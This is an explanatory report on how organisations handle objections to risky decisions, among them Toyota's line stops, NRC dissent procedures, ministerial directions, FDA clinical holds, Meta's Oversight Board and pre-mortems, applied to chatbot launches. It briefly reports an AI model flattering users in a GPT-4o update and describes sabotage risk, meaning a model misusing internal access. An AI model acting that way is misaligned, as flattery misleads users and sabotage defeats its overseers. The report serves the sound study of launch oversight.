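No experiment has isolated what makes a right to stop the line effective, but the examples of Toyota, Ford and the hospitals suggest five conditions: others can see the fault, stopping takes little time or money, help comes at once, nobody is blamed for a false alarm, and people soon learn whether the alarm was right. A chatbot launch meets some of these conditions and could be made to meet others.

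Visibility is the hardest condition to meet. A team leader can look at the same crooked door panel as the worker who pulled the cord, and the doctor at Virginia Mason could see that the test results were missing. A fault in a chatbot's manner is a pattern across many conversations, and two people can read the same answer and disagree about whether it is warm or fawning. Some launch faults, such as a failed safety test, are easier to see. For the rest, a tester can save the answers that caused the unease so that others can examine them. The tester doesn't have to diagnose the problem, just as the Toyota worker can leave the diagnosis to the team leader.

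The greater the loss from a stop, the more often alarms have to be right to justify stopping. If a true alarm prevents harm *H* and each stop causes a loss *C*, stopping is worthwhile on average when the share of true alarms is greater than *C*/*H*. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stop loses one car and letting a faulty car through is as bad as losing 50. Pulling the cord is then worthwhile if more than one alarm in 50 is right. If holding a chatbot update for two weeks does a fifth as much harm as a bad release, more than one alarm in five has to be right.

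The case for a hold is weaker when an update can be rolled back. A surgeon can't undo an incision, but OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. If a rollback would avoid three quarters of the harm, a hold before the launch prevents only the remaining quarter, and in the same example four alarms in five would have to be right to justify it. A two-week hold for every uneasy tester would then not be worthwhile. But if the hold lasts two days and costs a seventh as much, only one alarm in nine has to be right.

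When users don't notice a fault, the full harm remains and the case for holding the launch is stronger. A rollback is also slower than stopping a production line. Users had the flattering update for days, whereas Toyota's line stops within about a minute, while the fault is still inside the factory.

In other ways, a launch is easier to pause than an operation or an assembly line. No patient is under anaesthetic, and users keep the old version. The release date could also serve as the fixed position. Engineers would keep preparing the update while someone looks into the concern, and the launch would wait only if the concern were still unresolved on that date. This would avoid most of the delay, provided that testers get the model early enough. If the vibe check comes last, any investigation delays the launch.

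Immediate help depends on staffing. Virginia Mason has a specialist on duty at all hours, and Toyota keeps team leaders free to help. In April 2025, a chatbot tester with a doubt could raise it in a Slack channel, but there is no sign that anyone was assigned to drop other work, read the worrying answers and try to turn them into a test. A developer could create that role. Once someone can describe the suspicious behaviour, OpenAI's simulation on past conversations could search for it before the launch, though it could not find faults that build up over weeks.

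Outsiders cannot easily tell whether testers at an AI company are blamed for false alarms. Ford's experience suggests that what testers do is better evidence than the company's policy. A company whose testers raised a concern about almost every update would probably be healthier than one whose testers raised none all year, even if most of the concerns were false alarms.

Of these conditions, feedback is the one a chatbot launch meets least well. A Toyota worker usually learns within a minute whether the part was faulty. If a developer holds an update and retrains the model, nobody finds out what the original would have done to users, so the objection is never shown to be right or wrong. If the company launches anyway, the answer may take months and be hard to separate from the effects of later updates. OpenAI's A/B testing gives results quickly, but in April 2025 it measured how much people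 liked the flattery.

A developer could still record each doubt before the launch, along with what the tester expected to go wrong, and check it against users' complaints and later tests. After a few dozen updates, it would have a rough idea of how often its testers are right. The calculation above requires that number, and nobody outside the companies knows it. Launches that were held back would leave gaps in the record, but the developer could fill some of them by releasing a disputed version to a small group of volunteers and looking for the fault the tester had described.

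## Duties to answer an objection: nuclear regulators, ministers' written directions and clinical holds

Public bodies take months to reach decisions and, unlike car factories, seldom let anyone halt the work. They mostly rely on a duty to answer, under which the decision-maker may overrule an objection but must give reasons.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, lets its own staff challenge its decisions. In Britain, the top official of a government department can require a minister to put the order for a doubtful project in writing. The US energy secretary must publicly accept or reject advice from the independent Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can pause a drug trial, but it must give its reasons and meet deadlines.

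| | NRC staff objections | Ministers' directions | Defense nuclear board | FDA clinical hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may object | Employees and contractors | The department's accounting officer | The board's members, acting together | The FDA's reviewing division |
| Grounds | Any differing view on a settled position related to the agency's mission | Spending that is irregular, improper, poor value or unfeasible | Inadequate protection of public health and safety | Unreasonable risk, unqualified investigators, or misleading or missing information |
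| Deadline | Goal of 135 business days until 2026, now 11–21 | None | 45 days, which the board can extend by up to 45 | 30 days for the FDA's written reasons, and 30 for its reply to a full response |
| Who answers | The head of the office responsible | The minister | The energy secretary | The company answers the FDA, which must then reply |
| What is public | The case file and a summary, but only if the objector asks and managers agree | The letters, unless confidential | The recommendation and the reply | Usually nothing from the FDA |
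| Last word | The Executive Director or the Commission | The minister | The secretary, or the president if the threat is imminent | The FDA |

### How NRC staff object

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two procedures for handling objections, and which one applies depends on timing. While a document is still a draft, an employee who disagrees with it can refuse to concur and give reasons on a form. Under the directive of the NRC (2020), a senior manager above the signatory handles the objection, and the signatory receives the form with the draft. Managers must not hold the employee accountable for the delay, but they can sign the document before the process has finished.

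Once the agency has settled its position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion (DPO). The NRC (2023) directive sets out the steps.

1. The objector describes the agency's position, the disagreement, the likely consequences and some alternatives.
2. A programme manager screens the filing and may first bring the two sides together to look for a quick settlement.
3. A panel, normally of three people, takes the case. One member comes from a list of names that the objector may supply, and the chair normally comes from another office.
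4. The panel writes a short summary of the issues and asks the objector to agree to it before investigating.
5. The panel reports to the head of the office responsible for the disputed position. That person may reject the panel's advice but must give reasons that an independent reader could follow.
6. An employee has 15 business days to appeal to the NRC's Executive Director, or to the Commission itself if the office reports to it. Contractors cannot appeal.

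The objector doesn't have to quantify the concern. The form uses ratings of high, medium or low for the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity, and the panel must ignore the objector's qualifications and motives. An unquantified concern is therefore easier to raise this way than through NASA's formal dissent, which excludes vague objections. But the objector still has to describe the consequences and propose an alternative, which a person with only a sense of unease cannot do.

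Filing an objection does not suspend the disputed decision. Managers must act quickly if the objection appears to involve an immediate danger to the public. Otherwise the objector must keep doing any work that follows from the final decision.

### Diablo Canyon, from objection to appeal

Michael Peck was the NRC's chief resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. In 2011 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, reported that three nearby faults could cause much stronger ground shaking than the earthquake assumed in the plant's design. In the NRC's *Differing Professional Opinion* on the plant, Peck argued that the agency's response was inconsistent with its regulations and with the operating licence. He recommended shutting down both reactors until the company obtained a licence amendment.

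Peck began objecting through the internal procedures in 2012 and filed the DPO in June 2013. According to New Times, a local newspaper, the panel concluded that the licence needed no amendment because shaking from the Shoreline fault would not exceed levels that the plant's design and licensing already covered. Peck appealed, but on 9 September 2014 Mark Satorius, the Executive Director, rejected the appeal and told Peck he had defined the plant's licensing basis too narrowly. E-mails from the NRC show staff rushing to publish the case file the next day.

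In *Nuclear regulator again rebuffs safety inspectors concerns of quake safety* (2014), Friends of the Earth accused the NRC of suppressing the report for more than a year and deciding behind closed doors. Peck, the objector, was kinder about the process, writing in *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains* that the agency had "carefully considered" his recommendations. Their judgements differ partly because the NRC owed its answer to him. The NRC still restricts the papers in an open case to people who need them, which may let a panel work without outside pressure but leaves the public unable to judge the answer until the decision is final.

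### A doubt the model left out

Peck could point to a geological report, whereas an NRC employee who objected in a case at Grand Gulf, a plant in Mississippi, argued that the agency's method of measurement missed the problem. The plant's operators had failed to check that a backup way of cooling the reactor was available while the main one was out of service. In April 2017 a group of NRC officials used a computer model of accident risks to rate the lapse "green", meaning very low significance.

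One of those officials withdrew support for the rating eight days later. According to NRC's *DPO Case File for DPO-2017-009*, the official argued that the model could not represent wider failings in the plant's operations department, and that it assumed ordinary rates of human error rather than rates based on the plant's record. The official wanted the agency to use Appendix M, a procedure that relies on qualitative judgement. When that request failed, the official filed a non-concurrence and then a DPO.

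The panel upheld the green rating. It said that NRC rules assess each lapse separately and that the lapse on record was a failure to check the cooling, not the breakdown of a department, so the model was the right tool. The panel agreed with the objector that managers had not followed their own procedures after the official changed sides, and it thought that following them could have settled the matter about three months earlier.

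This was a careful answer, and the rule behind it exists for a good reason, since plants would get different ratings for the same mistake if inspectors could add their general impression of a plant to every rating. But the official was worried about the department, and the rule kept that worry out of the calculation. An organisation can answer an objection thoroughly without addressing the concern that prompted it. The official also complained that the regional administrator who had ruled on the non-concurrence would decide the DPO.

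Panels sometimes side with the objector. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*, a panel found that the NRC had not been justified in citing the Cooper plant in Nebraska for several supposed violations. The objector had thought the regulator was being too strict.

### Slow answers and wary staff

The NRC has often answered slowly. An NRC file list for a case about debris that could block emergency cooling dates the filing to 6 October 2008 and the appeal decision to 20 November 2009, more than 13 months later. At Grand Gulf, the panel took 145 days to write a report that was due in 75.

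Under the 2023 rules, the agency aimed to decide a DPO within 135 business days, or about six months, and an appeal within another 77 business days. By then the disputed decision may be very hard to reverse. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) urged the agency to speed up DPOs, settle more disputes without escalation and match its effort to the safety significance of each issue.

The NRC did much the same in March 2026, under pressure from Congress and an executive order to license reactors more efficiently. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), it now aims to finish a DPO in 11 to 21 business days and a non-concurrence in 11 to 15, down from 59. Staff assigned to a case will work on nothing else, and a screening tool will rank each case by safety significance. Mike King, the agency's Executive Director, said the changes would not make reviews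 less thorough.

Freeing people to work on a case is a sound way to save time, much like Toyota's practice of keeping team leaders available. The screening is riskier for unquantified concerns, because a tool that ranks problems by danger may place a problem low when nobody can measure how dangerous it is. The case will then get fewer resources for assessing the danger. The agency's evidence that the new targets are realistic comes from two trials, which averaged 7.5 business days. Both were non-concurrences, so they provide little evidence about DPOs.

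It is also hard to tell whether staff trust these procedures. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* found in 2000 that employees strongly believed filing would harm their careers. A later survey was much more favourable. NRC (2014) contacted 12 current employees who had filed DPOs, and nine replied. All nine said managers had heard their views, eight felt fairly treated, and seven thought the process had added value to the final decision. But the sample was very small and left out anyone who had quit, perhaps because of how the agency had treated them, as well as people who had doubts but never filed.

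In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures from staff, managers and outsiders. The NRC's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay but could not confirm or refute the rest. Most of those he asked agreed that the agency should keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal hearing. That is reasonable as a matter of employees' rights, but it is a low standard for a safety procedure. Harrison also warns against judging the system by the number of filings, which can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. The agency makes thousands of decisions a year, and staff formally object about ten times or fewer.

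### Orders in writing

Each British government department has an accounting officer, usually its permanent secretary, the top civil servant. The officer answers directly to Parliament for how the department spends public money, and must check that a project is within the law and Parliament's rules, meets standards of public conduct, offers good value and can be carried out. If a project fails one of these tests, the officer raises the problem with the minister. A minister who still wants the project must order it in writing, and the officer then carries out the order.

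The officer has no veto, but a direction transfers responsibility for the spending to the minister. This gives the officer a selfish reason to object, because an officer who approves a bad project without a direction will have to defend it before Parliament. NASA's engineers have no such incentive, and silence is often safer for them. The test doesn't require a number. The Northern Ireland Department of Finance's *Ministerial Directions*, which covers a parallel system there, describes the test as whether the officer could justify the activity if asked to defend it.

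The government has presumed since 2011 that it will publish these directions. Its collection, *Ministerial Directions*, has none from 2011 to 2014 and some from every year between 2015 and 2026 except 2017. According to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2015), the Treasury counted 27 directions between 2005 and 2015. A later, undated answer on the same site gives the number published since April 2011 as 41, all of which must date from 2015 or later. Permanent secretaries requested 38 of them. If a direction has to stay secret, the officer shows it to the chairs of two parliamentary committees and explains why it is confidential and when it might be published.

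The best-known case is Kids Company, a charity for vulnerable young people in London. In June 2015 Richard Heaton, the permanent secretary at the Cabinet Office, advised ministers that a £3 million grant to the charity would not be good value. Two ministers, Matthew Hancock and Oliver Letwin, directed him to pay it. The charity closed in August, within days of receiving the money. The letters were public, so anyone could see who had doubted the grant and who had ordered it. Auditors later found that officials had been worried about the charity's finances since 2002, but departments kept funding it and nobody used the power to demand a direction before 2015.

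Officials have also requested written directions when they did not know whether a scheme was good value. In July 2020 Jim Harra, the head of Britain's tax authority, asked for one on "Eat Out to Help Out", a plan to subsidise restaurant meals during the pandemic, because its effects were too uncertain for him to establish that it was good value. Rishi Sunak, then the chancellor, issued the direction the same day. The scheme started on time, with Sunak's acceptance of the uncertainty on record.

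Of the four rules, this one is closest to a reasoned override, which is a decision to go ahead despite an objection, signed by a named person who gives written reasons. Harrison found a similar rule at the FDA's drug centre, where a manager who decides against a recommendation must write a memo explaining why. An override takes little time, and the person who signs it has to consider how it will look if the objector turns out to be right.

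There may be few directions because ministers drop weak projects when an official mentions a direction, and those successes leave no public trace. Officials may also avoid asking for one, because a published direction embarrasses the minister they work for every day. Kids Company fits the second explanation, but one case cannot show which is more common.

### A secretary who must accept or reject

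The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees safety at the sites where the US Department of Energy makes nuclear weapons and stores the waste. Congress created the board in 1988, and the president appoints its members, up to five in all. It sends recommendations to the energy secretary after giving the department a chance to comment on a draft, but it cannot order the department to do anything.

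Once a recommendation appears in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, the secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part, and the board can allow up to 45 more. If the secretary rejects any of it, the board can reaffirm or revise its advice within 30 days. The secretary must then make a final decision, publish it with reasons and report to Congress. If the secretary accepts, the department must write a plan to carry out the advice. When the board sees an imminent or severe threat to the public, the president makes the decision instead of the secretary.

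The system's strength is that the board's objections cannot simply lapse. A secretary who rejects its advice has to do so openly, and again if the board persists. But the procedure is slow and needs a permanent staff of experts, so it suits a few large problems at a time. Individual engineers have no right to a reply from the secretary, and the board decides whether to take up their concerns.

In 2011 the board did take one up. An engineering manager at a radioactive waste treatment plant under construction in Hanford, Washington, said he had lost his post for raising technical concerns. The board investigated and told the secretary that the project's culture deterred people from reporting safety problems. The department accepted the board's recommendation within weeks but disputed some of the findings behind it, and the board had to ask for clarification. Accepting a recommendation can therefore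 be evasive too, because it ends the argument without settling whether the objector was right.

### A pause with a clock

In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must send the FDA its plans and its evidence so far, then wait 30 days. The trial may begin if the FDA does not object in that time. This is a time-limited hold, a pause that ends on a set date unless someone with authority extends it. It applies to every new drug, so it starts even if nobody has raised a concern.

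If reviewers find a problem, the FDA can impose a clinical hold, which delays a planned trial or suspends one under way. For a first trial in humans, the grounds in the regulations include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, and too little information to assess the risk. The FDA can also hold a later trial if its design clearly cannot meet its aims.

The information ground for a clinical hold puts the burden of proof on the company. Unlike NASA's managers before Challenger's launch, an FDA reviewer can treat inconclusive data as a reason to wait, without estimating the danger. But the reviewer must say what information is missing, so a feeling that something is off is not enough.

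Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA normally tries to resolve a deficiency with the company before it imposes a clinical hold. It can impose the hold by telephone, but the director of the reviewing division must send a written explanation within 30 days. When the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to lift the hold or explain why it will continue. The company can't restart in the meantime, but it can appeal within the agency.

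The deadline therefore limits how long the FDA may take to explain a hold, but not how long the hold lasts. The trial cannot start until the company answers adequately. A pause that expired automatically would limit the loss from a mistaken objection, but the company could wait for it to end instead of answering.

The opening 30 days have the opposite weakness. A reviewer who is still uneasy on the last day must either let the trial begin or find grounds for a hold. The deadline encourages early work, but it could also lead to some holds that reviewers would not impose if they had another week. A shorter pause makes both problems worse because people have less time to turn a doubt into a definite question.

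Unlike the other bodies, the FDA usually doesn't publish its clinical holds or the reasons for them, because the existence of an unapproved drug trial can be a trade secret. Companies often announce holds themselves, in their own words. Outsiders therefore can't easily check how often the agency's reasons are good.

### Comply or explain

Britain's "comply or explain" rule for company boards creates a duty to answer for thousands of decisions without any regulator ruling on them. It came from a committee chaired by the businessman Sir Adrian Cadbury, which the accountancy profession, the London Stock Exchange and the Financial Reporting Council set up in 1991 after several corporate scandals. The committee's 1992 report contained a code of good practice, covering matters such as how to stop one person from dominating a board. The stock exchange then required listed companies to state whether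 they followed the code and to give reasons where they did not.

The committee preferred "comply or explain" to a law because a legal minimum would encourage companies to obey the letter and ignore the purpose. Companies also differ, so a rule that suits most may harm a few. Shareholders judge the explanation and can vote against the directors if they find it weak. In 2008 the retailer Marks & Spencer broke with the code by making its chief executive, Stuart Rose, chairman as well. It defended the decision in a letter to shareholders, and a sizeable minority refused to support him.

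The main criticism is that explanations become boilerplate, standard phrases that would fit any company. The evidence largely supports this. The economists Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 British companies from 1998 to 2004. More and more companies complied with the code, but those that departed from it often gave standard explanations, and some gave none. Investors rarely punished these companies as long as they were making money.

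Arcot and Bruno also found that companies which departed from the code for good, specific reasons performed better than those that simply complied. This suggests that readers can learn something about a company from the quality of its explanation, and that treating every departure as a failure would penalise some of the best companies. It doesn't prove that writing a good explanation improves a company, since well-run companies are probably better at explaining themselves.

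The Financial Reporting Council responded in its 2018 code by specifying that an explanation should give the background, a clear rationale, the effect of the departure and, if it is temporary, when the company expects to comply. These requirements help, though a company's lawyers can learn to meet them with formulaic answers.

Other details of the rules make it harder to answer with boilerplate. At the NRC, the panel and the objector first agree on a statement of the issues, which the answer then has to address. The FDA must identify specific deficiencies, and the company can reply to each. Both arrangements depend on someone who knows the subject comparing the answer with the question, which shareholders with stakes in hundreds of companies seldom have time to do.

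### Meta and its Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has accepted a duty to answer objections from the Oversight Board, a body it created and funds through a trust. The board began taking cases in 2020. Users can appeal to it when Meta removes a post or leaves one up, and Meta can refer cases itself. If the board overturns a decision about a post, Meta must comply within seven days unless doing so could break the law.

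The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Its recommendations are not binding, but Meta has to reply to each one publicly within 60 days. By early April 2023 the board had made 191 recommendations. According to the board's annual report for 2022, Meta had fully or partly implemented, or reported progress on, around two thirds of them.

That figure is encouraging but covers different outcomes, since "reported progress" may mean only that Meta says it has started. In late 2022 the board criticised a programme that gave celebrities, politicians and business partners extra protection before Meta removed their posts, and it made 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to adopt 26 of them "in full or in part". The reader has to check each reply to learn what "in part" left out.

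The board therefore keeps its own tally of what Meta has done instead of relying on Meta's description. It counts a recommendation as implemented only after seeing published evidence. It has separate categories for work that Meta says it already does but publishes nothing to prove, and for replies that omit or reframe what the board asked. This works as a check on boilerplate because the objector is a permanent body with staff to read the answers, whereas a single employee would struggle to do the same.

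The duty also covers only the questions that the board has raised. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on hateful speech. The board decided its next cases on the subject in April, when the new rules had been in force for three months, and complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and departed from its regular procedure.

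## Pre-mortems and devil's advocates: what the experiments found

A duty to answer objections helps only if someone objects, and many people with doubts never do. Nobody spoke up when a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed with launching Challenger. Pre-mortems and devil's advocates are meant to bring out the case against a plan without relying on anyone's courage. In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and lists the reasons. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a proposal, whatever their own view. Psychologists have tested both, mostly in small experiments and often on students.

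### How to run a pre-mortem

Gary Klein, an American psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions, invented the pre-mortem because he thought many projects fail when people keep their reservations to themselves during planning. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the steps but gives little detail about timing beyond allowing "the next few minutes" for writing. McDermott (2023), who learned the method from Klein and uses it at the American research organisation MITRE, gives more exact times. Their combined instructions are roughly as follows.

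1. Before the exercise, the leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. In the first minute, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. McDermott suggests describing a crystal ball that shows the failure but not its cause.
3. For the next two minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of, especially reasons that would normally seem impolite. "Budget" is too vague.
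4. The project manager reads out one reason, then each of the others reads a different one, and they go round until everything is on a list that all can see. With eight people giving three reasons each, at half a minute per reason, this takes 12 minutes.
5. For two more minutes, everyone writes down what he or she could do to make the failure less likely.
6. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

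McDermott says the whole exercise can take less than 30 minutes, while the Alliance for Decision Education recommends one to two hours. In an example from McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, the leader speaks first to show that honesty is welcome, but McDermott lets the leader pick anyone to start. This is advice from practitioners, and the experiments described below did not compare these variations.

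The main idea is to ask people for their doubts rather than for comments. At a class in 2022, Klein gave his audience time to read the agenda and asked for comments, but nobody spoke. When he asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands shot up. McDermott raised hers because she had noticed the odd order of events but assumed he had a reason for it. A pre-mortem goes further by requiring everyone to supply a criticism, which makes staying silent the awkward choice.

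Klein's best example concerns software for planning military air campaigns. During the pre-mortem, a man who had said nothing in a long opening meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. The team switched to it, and Klein reports that the project was highly successful. The inventor of a method naturally picks cases in which it worked, so this example shows how a pre-mortem can help but not how often it does.

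### Where the 30% comes from

Advice on pre-mortems often includes the claim that they make people 30% better at predicting why a plan will fail. Klein attributes it to a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which he says found that imagining that an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". The researchers called this prospective hindsight.

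The study found less than Klein claimed, according to Collins's review chapter *The premortem*. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were good, so the word "correctly" is Klein's addition.

A 30% increase would take someone from ten reasons to 13. If two of the original ten were sound and the extra three are just as good on average, the longer list contains 2.6 sound reasons. If the extra three are padding, it still contains two, and someone has three more to check. The study's results fit either case. More reasons may still be useful before a launch, since a single good one can be enough, but the 30% increase is not evidence that the extra reasons include a good one.

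Later versions of the claim depart further from the study. The Alliance for Decision Education says that people who imagine an event has already occurred have "a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes", which is lower than the 50% chance of guessing correctly between two possible answers.

### Lower confidence and better lists

Klein tested his own method with Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins in 2010. As Collins describes the experiment, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 influenza. They were divided among five conditions, which included a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. The pre-mortem reduced students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list. Veinott and her colleagues thought this was because the students took the failure as certain and thought only about its causes.

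The students then proposed solutions, and confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. They may have improved the plan, or writing down remedies may be reassuring even if nobody carries them out, which would be a bad result for a team about to launch something.

*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), a conference poster, reports a similar effect with a different plan. The researchers asked 53 students to imagine an e-mail from their university giving them five days to change their passwords after a possible security breach. Some students imagined that this plan had failed completely, some that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. All rated their confidence in the plan from 0 to 100 before and after.

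Confidence fell more in the pre-mortem group than in the other two. The difference was about four fifths of the usual spread between individuals (an effect size of 0.81), which psychologists consider large. But each group had only about 18 students, and small studies often overstate effects. In a second experiment with 43 students, people lost about as much confidence doing the pre-mortem alone as in a group, though a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference. If the result holds, a reviewer who works remotely or dislikes meetings could do a pre-mortem alone.

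Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. Both experiments used a single plan, so they cannot show whether a pre-mortem lowers confidence more in a bad plan than in a good one. If it lowers both equally, a launch committee that uses it will stop more faulty products but also delay more sound ones, just as it would if told to be more cautious.

The best evidence that pre-mortems produce better criticism, and not only more doubt, comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff on 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, which Collins describes in detail. Teams of four to six learned either brainstorming or the pre-mortem, then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to improve a torpedo. The torpedo exploded on contact, and a new fuse would also set it off near its target. Senior academics scored the risks without knowing which method a team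 had used. A risk counted as high quality if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

The pre-mortem teams found significantly more high-quality risks and proposed better changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project in which some serious problems had surprised everyone, and the pre-mortem teams were also better at identifying those. This comes closer than the 1989 study to showing that people can "correctly identify" reasons for failure. But 101 people in teams of that size make only about 20 teams, roughly ten per method, and all of them worked on the same torpedo.

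Few researchers have tested whether a pre-mortem improves people's later performance. In one set of field exercises, 52 army cadets worked in teams under time pressure, half using a pre-mortem and half using the standard military method of evaluating a plan. The pre-mortem teams committed fewer fouls and took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises.

### Blaming the weather

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), a poster on four studies with 2,345 participants, reports a result less favourable to pre-mortems. Participants predicted basketball play-offs (937 people), predicted fantasy football results (708), set themselves a health goal (615) or solved anagrams (85). Some imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons why. Others imagined that they had done well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or skipped the exercise. Participants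 could then try to improve their results, for example by doing more research or changing a prediction.

Gandhi found that the pre-mortem reduced overconfidence, as in the earlier studies, especially compared with imagining success. But it also made people more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. It did not affect whether they took steps to improve their results.

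These participants worked individually online on their own predictions and goals, so the results may not carry over to a team of professionals. The tendency to blame outside causes would still be a serious weakness in a launch review. A team that has just built a chatbot update could easily fill its list with competitors, hostile journalists and users who misread the announcement. In one of Klein's examples, an executive blamed the imagined failure of a billion-dollar environmental project on interest fading when the chief executive retired. That may well have been a real risk, but the team could do little about it.

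A leader could ask for reasons that lie within the team's control. For a chatbot, the leader might ask which part of the training, or which missing test, caused the failure. Nobody appears to have tested whether this works. Outsiders may be more useful because they have no reason to protect the team.

A pre-mortem appeals to people with an unquantified concern mainly because it asks for a guess, without proof or a probability. Testers who could say only that GPT-4o felt slightly off might have found it easier to complete the sentence "users hated it because…". The guess may be wrong, but it gives the team something specific to look for. NASA's formal dissent and the NRC's differing opinion processes both require a clearer statement than many testers could give at the start.

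### Devil's advocates and people who mean it

The devil's advocate was originally an official of the Catholic Church who argued against making a candidate a saint. In business, it is usually a manager or consultant who has to find the flaws in a proposal before the group decides. The role is meant to let people criticise a popular plan without seeming disloyal, because everyone knows that criticism is their job.

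Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis combined the results of laboratory experiments on devil's advocacy. The experiments typically gave people a business problem and an expert's recommended solution. In some conditions, people also received a devil's advocate's critique or a complete counter-plan based on opposite assumptions, a method called dialectical inquiry. Schwenk found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with expert advice alone. The evidence for the counter-plan was weaker.

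However, an expert's recommendation that nobody challenges is a weak baseline. Critics of devil's advocacy think it should be compared with a colleague who really disagrees. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues tested this in two papers published in 2001, comparing groups that heard a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone was assigned to argue the same position.

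The sincere dissenter led the others to think of more original ideas, while the devil's advocate tended to make them think up more arguments for the view they already held. Nemeth and her colleagues also varied what the group knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissent was more effective even when the group knew that he agreed with the position he had to argue. They concluded that the effect of real disagreement is difficult to reproduce by assigning someone to disagree.

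The two lines of research are compatible, since an assigned critic may be better than none but worse than a sincere one. Both rely on short laboratory discussions, where nobody's career is at stake. In a company, a sincere dissenter may stay silent, and then the assigned critic is the only one available.

The difference matters more when the doubt is only a feeling. Anyone can present an objection based on a calculation, and listeners can check the numbers. An unquantified concern comes from a particular person's reaction after hours with the product. A devil's advocate who has not had that reaction can only list general objections to launching, which colleagues have probably heard before.

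Assigning a devil's advocate could also do harm. Colleagues who are used to a ritual objection at every meeting may mistake a sincere one for routine, which leaves a worried tester worse off. But the role also gives cover to someone who already has doubts. A launch manager who wants a devil's advocate would therefore do well to ask the testers who liked the new version least, and to tell the meeting that those testers' objections are sincere.

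### Permanent critics in Israel and at Anthropic

Israel made the devil's advocate role permanent after Egypt and Syria attacked it by surprise in October 1973. Its military intelligence service had firmly believed that Egypt was not ready for war, and had explained away the signs that it was. The service later created a small review department known as *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely".

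In 2007, Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, described how the department works. Experienced officers write papers that contradict the service's own assessments and examine disasters that nobody expects. The papers go straight to the head of military intelligence and the country's main decision-makers, so an analyst's manager cannot withhold them. This solves the problem seen with Challenger, where the warning about the O-rings stopped two levels below the top.

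There is no good evidence that the department has made Israeli intelligence more accurate. Its successes would be hard to see, and nobody can know how Israel would have done without it. It did not keep Israel from being surprised by Hamas's attack from Gaza in October 2023. Israeli press reports afterwards claimed that the department's head had warned in the preceding weeks that a confrontation might be close. If so, a critic with direct access to the top gave a correct warning, and the people who received it did not act on it.

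One possible reason is that officials expect contrary papers from a department whose job is to write them. If the department argues that war is near whenever the analysts say it is not, the reader learns almost nothing from another such paper. A standing critic needs to say how strongly it believes each objection and to agree with the majority when the majority seems right.

Anthropic has a team with a similar purpose, Alignment Stress-Testing, which looks for weaknesses in the company's own safety arguments. In October 2025 the company published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, meaning that a model might misuse its access inside an organisation and so contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low but not completely negligible for the models covered. It published the report with reviews by the stress-testing team and METR, an outside organisation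 that evaluates AI models. Both reviewers broadly accepted the conclusion but criticised some of the reasoning.

Publishing an internal critic's review lets outsiders see what the company's own staff found unconvincing. But internal critics work for the company whose argument they attack, which is why METR's separate review was valuable. Critics also need a written argument to examine. A report on sabotage risk has claims and evidence that they can go through one by one, while a decision to change a chatbot's tone may rest on a page of test scores. A launch team could give critics something to question by writing a short explanation of why its update is good for users, including those who use the chatbot for months.

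### A language model as the critic

A developer could also give the role to a language model, which costs little and carries no career risk. Chun-Wei Chiang, Zhuoran Lu and colleagues tested this in 2024 with groups of people who made decisions using recommendations from another AI system. They built four versions of a devil's advocate, which differed in whether they argued against the AI system's recommendation or the group's majority view, and in whether they could respond to what people said.

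Advocates that argued against the AI system's recommendation showed some promise in helping groups follow the recommendation when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong. People rated the conversational versions as better and more cooperative, and an advocate did not usually make the task feel much harder. The researchers described their evidence as suggestive.

In a launch review, the favourable test scores play a similar role to the AI system's recommendation. A model could generate objections to them, such as what the A/B test left out or which users' poor results are hidden by the average. It could do this for every minor update, which no committee has time to do. But it would be an extreme case of Nemeth's role-player, because everyone knows that it holds no opinion of its own. A developer would also probably use one of its own models, which might have the same fault it is supposed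 to find.

A better use of a model may be to help a sincere doubter. A tester could give it the answers that seemed wrong, ask for possible explanations, and decide which one fits. The tester would still raise the objection, but could describe the problem more clearly. This is a suggestion that Chiang and colleagues did not test.

### What happens to the list
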